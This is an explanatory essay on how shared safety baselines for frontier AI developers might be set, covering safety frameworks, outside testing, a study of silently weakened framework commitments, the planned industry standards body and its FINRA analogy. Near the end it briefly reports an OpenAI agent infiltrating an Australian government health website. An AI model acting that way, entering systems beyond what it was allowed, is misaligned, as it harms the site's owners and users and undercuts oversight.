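# Setting shared baselines of good practice for AI safety

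## What a safety baseline is and who writes AI safety standards today

A safety baseline is a set of practices that every company in a given group ought to follow now. In artificial intelligence, the group is usually the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The baseline is a minimum, so a developer can do far more, but if it does less, anyone can point to the practices it failed to follow.

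AI has no floor of this kind that the whole field accepts. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit with more than 150 partners from several sectors, has announced a project to record what organisations actually do. In the announcement, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field has enough principles but lacks "a verified, shared baseline of what good practice actually looks like". There are plenty of documents, and many mention the same few practices, but they differ greatly in how strongly they call for them. The differences are easiest to see in a single practice, such as outside testing, in which people who do not work for the developer test a new model for dangerous abilities before the developer releases it.

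### Outside testing as principle, promise, standard and law

A principle states a value or an aim without specifying how to achieve it. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and ten principles from the talks were published on 4 December. One is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). A developer could take that as a reason to bring in outside testers or to spend more on its own testing, and nobody could show that it had misread the text. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and that John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it falls to engineers to turn them into practice.

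A commitment is a public promise to follow a practice, which makes it narrower than a principle. In November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. Unlike a principle, this commitment can be broken, for example by a signatory that refuses all outside testers. But "some" doesn't specify which models testers can examine, whether they can do so before or after release, or how much access they get. BetaKit adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the promises.

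Developers also publish longer documents called safety frameworks, which describe how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches set thresholds. A framework's provisions on outside testing bind only the developer that wrote them, and that developer can change them.

Best practice is the most protective practice that people know to be workable, whether or not most developers follow it. For outside testing, UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives a fairly full picture of what it might look like. The evaluators are independent and know the subject, and they get enough time. They can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further, to find out what a determined user could turn it into. They get a version without the safety measures, so that they learn what somebody would have in hand after defeating those measures. They can examine the filters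 and other software around the model as well as the model itself, and they can discuss their results publicly, apart from trade secrets and dangerous details. A developer that gave one evaluator a few days with the ordinary public product would have done outside testing, and would be nowhere near this. (The same document warns that some of its suggestions may turn out infeasible or undesirable, so not every item on the list has earned the name of best practice yet.)

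A baseline consists of the parts of that list that every frontier developer can do today. It might require that an independent evaluator gets a fixed number of weeks with each new frontier model before release, and leave the rest to more ambitious developers. Best practice improves whenever one developer does something better than anyone did before, but a baseline changes only when the people who set it agree to change it.

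A baseline also has to be the same for everyone. In December 2026 the White House announced that six companies would have "minimum internal standards" for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These minimums are internal to each company, so the six could end up with different ones.

A technical standard specifies how to carry out a task, so that different people do it the same way and can compare their results. A standard for testing a model, for example, specifies which tests to run, under what conditions, and how to report the outcome. A technical standard need not oblige anyone to do anything, but a baseline or a law can refer to it. Standardisation is difficult for AI because the methods have to exist first, and in 2023 the UK government found that there were no accepted ways to test many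 relevant properties of models.

A baseline can also be a law, which a state imposes and can punish people for breaking. In November 2026 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, recommended that companies be required to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, says that the state, "not companies themselves", should set the baseline standards. The legislature has yet to take up these proposals, but Newsom had recently signed two laws that would help to carry them out, one on independent organisations that verify AI systems and one on a state registry of AI auditors.

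The same practice can move from one of these forms to another with little change in content. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share frontier models with a new standards body up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The tests could stay the same throughout, but a developer that skipped them would at first face some embarrassment and later lose the American market.

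### The bodies involved

A safety baseline for frontier developers covers only companies that build frontier models, so its scope depends on how "frontier model" is defined. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, uses a working definition of a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This threshold rises every year, so a company that doesn't improve its models drops out of the group.

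OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, when demands for government regulation were growing (Eliaçık, 2023, *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, and Anthropic team up for Frontier AI*). Amazon and Meta joined later. By TechCentral's count, which evidently leaves out the Chinese companies, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July 2026. The Forum is a non-profit. According to its *Our mission* page, it does not lobby and has three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping information flow between industry, government, academia and civil society. Its members fund it through fees and their representatives make up its board, so the companies whose conduct the best practices describe also oversee the body that identifies those practices.

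To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, according to the forum's *Membership* page. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. This comes close to a rule on outside testing, but a company could support such evaluations in general and still release a particular model without one. In March 2025 the members also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, described on the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies have since begun planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

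Evaluators do the outside testing. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, is among the best known. Its *Featured Research* page marks each evaluation as either a partnership with the developer or work with no company involvement. The partnerships run from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The evaluations without company involvement all date from 2025 and cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. An evaluator can test a closed model before release only if the developer grants access. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft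 pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers for this reason.

Governments also have bodies that test AI models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models. Some of the people planning the new industry authority doubt that the center has the resources for increasingly complicated tests, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and several other countries have similar bodies.

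Formal standards bodies are much older than AI safety standards. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, writes technical standards for most industries through committees of national delegations. AI rules may refer to these bodies' standards. CalMatters reports that the California recommendations would have the state set its own standards for safety, security and transparency while referring to national and international ones.

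Civil society groups, which speak for all or part of the public, often get involved at a later stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace among its reviewers. Reviewers can get a sentence changed, but it is much harder for them to change what the document is about.

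### How developers came to write safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and METR published a primer on such policies at about the same time. A Frontier Model Forum report on the frameworks says more than a dozen companies have followed, including all six Forum members. According to the report, companies wanted frameworks because ordinary risk management relies on a record of past failures, while the worst risks from AI would come from abilities that no model had yet shown, so developers needed a way to make decisions before those abilities appeared.

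A framework begins with a short list of risk areas. The usual three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyber attacks, and models that act on their own against human intentions or speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Every Forum member covers at least two of the three. A risk should meet four tests to get on the list: the model makes it worse than existing tools such as search engines do, there is a credible path to the harm, the harm would be severe and large in scale, and it might strike suddenly or be impossible to undo. These tests exclude a lot. For instance, the British document also asked developers to evaluate models for bias and discrimination, which a framework built on the Forum's four tests is unlikely to mention. Developers may cover such matters in other policies, but a baseline drawn only from the frameworks would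 omit them.

For each risk area, the developer then works out who would attempt the harm, which steps they would find difficult, and where a model might help. From this it derives a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the usual safeguards no longer suffice. Meta gives the example of "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario where the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. If a model crosses the threshold, harm won't necessarily follow, but the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters on answers or tighter security around the weights. It then assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. If the risk is still too high, the developer holds back the release or pauses training. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets a company wait until a model is dangerous before adding heavy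 safeguards, while stating in advance what it will do at that point.

The second judgement is the weak point. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether its measures "effectively reduce" the potential harms. Each test is a matter of judgement, and the developer is the first to decide whether its own safeguards meet it.

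Developers also have to choose whether to measure a new model's risk against a fixed point in the past or against what is already on the market, and none of them can solve this problem alone. A fixed point gives a clear benchmark, but a careful company may put itself at a disadvantage if its rivals keep weaker safeguards. If every company counts only the risk its own model adds, each addition can look small while the total keeps rising, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum leaves the question open in its report but suggests that common industry practices might help, which is a fair argument for a shared baseline from the developers' own side.

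Frameworks also cover governance, meaning who inside the company is responsible for these measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the frameworks typically provide for internal and external oversight and for periodic updates.

Governments soon began asking AI companies to publish their safety policies. Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish theirs, and on 27 October it released a guide to help people read and compare them. The guide describes nine processes, six of which many leading companies had already promised in July of that year. The first, "responsible capability scaling", is essentially a safety framework, in which a developer assesses risks, sets thresholds, ties safeguards to each threshold and prepares to pause. The government said it was not mandating any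 combination of policies and left companies to judge which parts applied to them. The companies that signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 still wrote their own frameworks, but they had to publish them before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to a 2024 update from the Frontier Model Forum.

### From separate texts to a shared floor

Turning such material into a baseline takes several steps, and their order matters. First, somebody has to decide who takes part, because a developer, an evaluator and a hospital worried about cyber attacks will want different things from a rule on outside testing. The participants then collect what developers have already promised, down to the "some independent testing" in the Paris call, so that they can build on existing commitments.

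The group then has to word the rule. The British guide called for risk thresholds so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one, and a rule on testing needs to be just as specific. Outsiders can check compliance with a rule that states a number of days and a type of access, but not with one that only says "appropriate". Precise wording also exposes disagreements, though. An evaluator may want six weeks where a developer offers one, and the group needs a way to reach agreement without just letting whoever has the most people in the room decide.

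Once a standard is written, someone other than the developers has to track whether each developer's models meet it and publish the results. Finally, the standard has to be enforced, so that a developer that releases an untested model loses something, such as a customer, a government contract or, in the later stage of Hassabis's plan, the right to sell the model.

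## Why it matters that developers write their own standards

A safety rule is supposed to let others hold a company to account. Whether it can do so when the company wrote the rule and can change it depends on what accountability involves. The political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it and pass judgement, and when it may face consequences. For example, a restaurant answers to a health inspector who can look around the kitchen and close the restaurant.

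For frontier developers, the argument runs like this:

1. A developer is accountable for safety only if someone else can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences.
2. Under a safety framework, the developer picks the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the rule.
3. Nobody outside the company has enough power over those decisions to make up for this.
4. So developers are not accountable for how they handle the most severe risks.

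A developer could be unaccountable in this sense and still be very careful. But the public would have to take its word for it, and a careless developer could publish a framework that looked much the same.

### Who can question, judge and punish a developer

Self-policing by companies is one possible reply to Bovens, but it's unclear who would penalize a company that ignored its own overseers. Reuters reports that the six companies in the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and that each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Auditors and committees can catch mistakes, and a committee that can delay a launch has real power. But the company hires the auditor, and the committee is part of the company's own board.

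Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, not just fines or court orders, so journalists, customers and researchers can all hold a developer to account to some degree, provided they can find out what it did.

The claim that the developer fills every role is broadly accurate, but outside evaluators run some of the tests, on terms the developer agrees to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also covers external review of the company's risk reports, including how to select reviewers and what access they get. Outsiders therefore help judge the results, but under rules that Anthropic wrote and can amend.

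The argument's weakest claim is that nobody outside the developers has enough power, and it is getting weaker. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a framework. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The state can also fine large developers that don't follow their frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

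Australia plans to go further. In November 2026 its government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and that a new regulator would enforce these requirements with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law or specified which companies the rules would cover.

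So some people can demand an explanation from a developer, and in California they can punish it for violating its own framework. But the developer still largely decides what that framework requires. If a threshold becomes inconvenient, the company can raise it, publish the new text with a reason, and comply with that instead. The argument therefore depends heavily on how developers revise their frameworks, and on whether anyone can tell.

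### How developers revise their frameworks

Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure this in *Silent Revision*. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy that shows every edit). Seven of the developers had at least two versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

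A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the developer's own account would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. It was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not what had happened to it, and silent if the account mentioned neither.

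xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs, which contain 392 material changes. Of these, 118 (30%) were silent and another 134 (34%) only partially announced. A reader of the developers' accounts would therefore have missed the substance of 64% of the changes.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent or partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
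| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, trial version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Some of the changes that developers leave out of their revision summaries are important. In the trial version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 keeps only a clause on third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion, and the changelog's twelve items don't include this change. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research originally gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The company later removed the example and referred only to "historical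 rates", but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Zhu also found that, across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. When these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Developers did not announce, or only partially announced, 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This gap is less certain than the overall rate because the comparison included only 54 strengthenings, but it appeared in seven of the eight pairs.

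There are a few reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty changes, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. But their agreement scores on whether the developer had announced the changes were only 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

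But nearly all of that disagreement was over whether a change was fully or partially announced. The models and Zhu agreed in 94% of cases on whether the developer had mentioned the change at all. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure, and it is bad enough. Counting by section of each document instead of by single commitment lowers the rates to 20% and 49%.

Weakening a commitment can also improve it. A developer might drop a test because it didn't measure anything useful, and Zhu's method would still record a removal. Zhu also doesn't claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. The people who write changelogs may be more interested in the new things they have built.

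The accountability argument depends less on a company's motive than on what an outsider can see. A regulator who reads that a company has made its safeguards "less prescriptive" doesn't know which safeguards to ask about. The Californian and European rules don't solve this, because a company can justify a revision without listing every commitment it changed. The rate on the broader measure was 60% for revisions made before the Californian law took effect and 67% for later ones. There are too few pairs to say that the law made no difference, but they show no sign of an improvement.

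Zhu proposes that developers should have to list each material change and its direction. This would take little work. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions. The one Zhu traced in full showed all five material changes, but the accompanying changelog and version history omitted or only partly announced two of them.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped a commitment, in place since 2023, to pause training of more powerful models if their abilities outran the company's safety measures. This is the most widely discussed change that any developer has made to a framework. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the policy's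 system of safety levels "implicitly requires" such a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls Version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reports. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it also wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry.

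These reasons have some merit. If the most cautious developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous model a few months later from a less careful company. That risk adds to the case for a shared baseline, and Anthropic's executives have made much the same argument.

The episode shows how little a developer's pledge binds it. Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had even included language about revising away key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On that reading, Anthropic broke none of its own rules. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. No one had the authority to settle the dispute, and Anthropic faced no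 penalty if the critics were right.

The publicity about the pause pledge also drew attention away from the rest of the revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes, 27 of which Anthropic left out of its account of the revision. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Anthropic then revised the policy four more times, reaching version 3.4 by 8 July.

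### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

One way to stop a developer from rewriting its own rules is to give the rules to a body that several developers share. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to set up such a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which began as a rather different proposal.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body with federal oversight, whose tests would be voluntary at first and later compulsory. The industry would provide most of the money, since testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who publish their models for anyone to use. The body would classify models as frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks.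 Over time, it would develop its own private tests so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

The idea was popular with people who might have been expected to dislike it. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised it. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

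The federal version then stalled. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had both questioned the need for new AI regulation. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

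The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By 24 September, the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

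According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define how AI companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. This last task may matter most, because whoever decides what "some independent testing" means is in practice writing the rule.

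The working group has not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to others, or how it would divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nobody has explained how membership would work or what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. The group has considered several well-known people for senior posts but has not yet approached some of them. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises the Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He is a respected safety researcher, but SAFA needs to look independent of its founders and would have to explain why it chose him.

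There was still no confirmed launch in early December 2026. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August, is now chair of Google DeepMind, and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

SAFA would fix part of the accountability problem if it worked as planned. A developer could no longer lower a threshold on its own, and auditors would need qualifications that the developer didn't set. But the founding companies could still lower the threshold together. They all want to release models and face the same competitors, so if the rules became a burden to all of them at once, none of them would have much reason to object.

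### Objections from companies outside the group

The sharpest criticism has come from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, The Straits Times reports, but disputes who should write them, who should have a say and whom they would serve.

To illustrate his worry, suppose SAFA required every frontier model to spend a month with an approved auditor and every developer to maintain a large security team. Google could easily afford this, but a smaller company might not be able to, and it would have had no say in the rule. A standard could also assume that developers can monitor their users or withdraw a model, which makes little sense for open-source models that anyone can download. 李 reports that some people in the industry share the fear that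 SAFA would become a barrier to entry.

However, under the current plan, Meta and most open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. At first, the burden would fall mainly on the companies that designed the plan, which would be unusual for a cartel. But the rules could later apply to other developers if their models reached a threshold set by SAFA. The simplest answer to Gomez would be to let those developers help write the standards now.

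Meta's opposition is different. Zuckerberg objected to the federal plan because he doubted the need for more regulation, whereas someone worried about accountability would want more oversight. The two objections have nevertheless had the same effect on SAFA. By helping to stall the federal plan, Meta and Nvidia made it more likely that three of their competitors would write the first shared rules, with no public body overseeing them.

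A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested wearily that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation. The three companies behind SAFA already belong to an industry body that identifies best practices, so it's fair to ask what a second one would do that the first could not. The most likely answer is enforcement, the least detailed part of the plan.

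### The comparison with FINRA

Hassabis and the SAFA working group both take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that American brokerage firms fund through membership fees. It writes and enforces rules for its members, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who work in the industry and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

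A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA, so the industry isn't policing itself alone. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, FINRA has to file its rule changes with the SEC, and a firm that FINRA has punished can eventually appeal there. On FINRA's board, governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry. Brokers who wanted to loosen a rule would have to get the change past both the board and the SEC.

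Under the current plan, SAFA would be modelled on FINRA but have no equivalent of the SEC overseeing it. Its members would judge their own rules, and no outside authority could refuse a change. This is the same gap that the accountability argument identifies in a single company's framework. The companies didn't choose this arrangement at first, and some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later. That might be hard to add because, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The SEC, whose expertise is in securities, would have to learn about AI, or Congress would have to give the job to another body.

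Even the full FINRA model has weaknesses for AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that such a body could be reasonable, but that whether people trusted it would depend on its design. They compare industry funding to the arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their debt. They also doubt that public board seats are enough, since the people who hold them can develop conflicts of interest.

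Nguyen and colleagues mainly recommend separating three jobs that a single body would otherwise combine. Only non-industry money would pay for the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for the shared testing tools, where their money can do less harm and their engineers are useful. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations, and they suggest pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. A developer that disliked a result would then have no power over the people who wrote the standard or ran the test.

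Several of their other proposals address ways a developer could undermine the body later. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement that ties its funding to access, including to unreleased models it uses internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. The body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one date soon goes out of date. It would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Nguyen and colleagues admit that nobody has yet done frontier evaluation at scale, and they want early results to carry an explicit warning that confidence is provisional.

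All of this would be slower and harder to arrange than an agreement between three companies. Their proposal also needs somebody to pay for the standards without taking industry money, and they don't say who. But their basic point is right that companies can supply most of the money and staff, but not a neutral party to bring everyone together.

### The case for letting developers write the rules

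The accountability argument, if it works, shows that something is missing when developers write their own rules, but not that someone else would write better ones.

Most of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for a company that builds one. A committee of outsiders might demand a test that measures nothing useful, or miss a danger that any engineer at the company would spot. Nguyen and colleagues accept that expertise has become concentrated in the private sector.

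This is a strong reason to involve developers in setting standards, but a much weaker reason to let them decide. How to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is a technical question, but on how much of that help is acceptable, an engineer's opinion counts for no more than that of anyone else who might catch the disease. The advocacy group ARI shows how one might separate these questions in *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, which proposes that a federal regulator set the standards, drawing on industry practice, the government's technical analysis and independent research. The regulator would need its own experts, or it would end up copying what the companies told it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want evaluation to become a career in itself, with rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators aren't always hoping for a job at the companies they evaluate.

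Developers can also act faster than governments. Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every three months and replace them once models outgrow them. Few legislatures could keep up with that. The federal plan for a standards body stalled within weeks, while the companies kept working.

But companies can loosen their own rules as quickly as they tighten them, and Zhu's figures suggest that they often do loosen them. ARI proposes letting standards rise but never fall below a level already set. The government would have an emergency power for threats that develop faster than the standards, with prompt review by a court. The ban on lowering standards would prevent a retreat like Anthropic's in February, but it would also make useless requirements hard to remove. The rule would therefore have to protect the level of safety while letting people change the test.

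The argument from confidential information is harder to answer. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, where their security is weak and what has gone wrong in their own tests. Someone without these facts will write worse rules, but publishing the facts could help an attacker. A body with access to every company's unreleased models would also be an obvious target for spies.

Nguyen and colleagues would handle this with several levels of disclosure. The public would see ratings, the developer would see detailed findings about its own model, and only people with security clearance would see the most dangerous capabilities. No such system will be leakproof, but the alternative is that the developer decides what everyone else gets to know. When an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website in 2026, the government called the incident unacceptable and said the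 disclosure had been inadequate. Australia is now considering whether to require companies to report such incidents within a set time, so that they would no longer choose when to report them.

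## Choosing who convenes the process and who takes part

Whoever convenes the process has more influence than the role suggests, because the convener usually picks the chair, sets the deadline and decides which draft the group discusses first. A group that chooses the wrong convener and the wrong participants can follow a fair procedure from then on and still produce a baseline that mostly suits the companies it covers.

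### Four possible conveners

The convener could be a government or group of governments, a formal standards body, an independent non-profit or an industry body. The choice should depend on whether people accept the convener's right to lead the process, how fast it works, how much it knows about frontier models, and how many developers and countries will follow the result.

An industry body has the developers' speed and expertise, and it reaches most frontier models because its members build them. But it has the least legitimacy. If SAFA's baseline matches what its three founders already do, outsiders will suspect that the founders chose it to suit themselves, even if the baseline is good.

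Formal standards bodies have the opposite profile. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) singles out the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as the most active and best established. Its members are national bodies, so its texts can spread to many countries. The trouble is speed. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had not yet endorsed a single one and that the delay worried it. In roughly the same period Anthropic wrote its first safety framework and got as far as version 3.0. (The comparison is a little unfair, because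 the European standards cover uses such as hiring and policing, where the rules have to protect people's fundamental rights, and nobody had tried to write technical standards for that before.)

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal to have government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute write standards. Their expertise would let them work faster than ISO and IEC, though some people might see them as less legitimate.

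A non-profit can move quickly and has no model to sell. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe, published the Dumfries House Principles within three months of the first meeting. But a charity can't make anyone attend. Ditchley's director told the Associated Press that the gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power", and most non-profits don't have royal backing. Partnership on AI has many partners to invite, and its planned record of actual practice would give a group a concrete starting point. The organisation would still depend on developers to provide the facts and follow the result.

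Governments can claim to act for the public, and they can later turn a baseline into law, which gives companies a reason to take part. Some governments also have skilled technical staff. But a government's authority usually ends at its borders, and its position can change after an election.

These conveners can also share the work. In June 2026 the British government launched a consortium on AI assurance (checking that AI systems do what their makers claim) with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). For frontier models, the most promising arrangement is probably for a government to call the meeting, a public safety institute to prepare the technical drafts, and developers to supply facts without controlling the agenda. The British government is now trying something similar on a much larger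 scale.

### The British plan for the G20

In 2027 Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would use the presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His precedent was the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 formed small working groups to agree on principles that each country then put into practice at home, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports.

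On 30 November Burnham gave a parliamentary committee more detail. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he proposed:

- Humans stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
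- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine.

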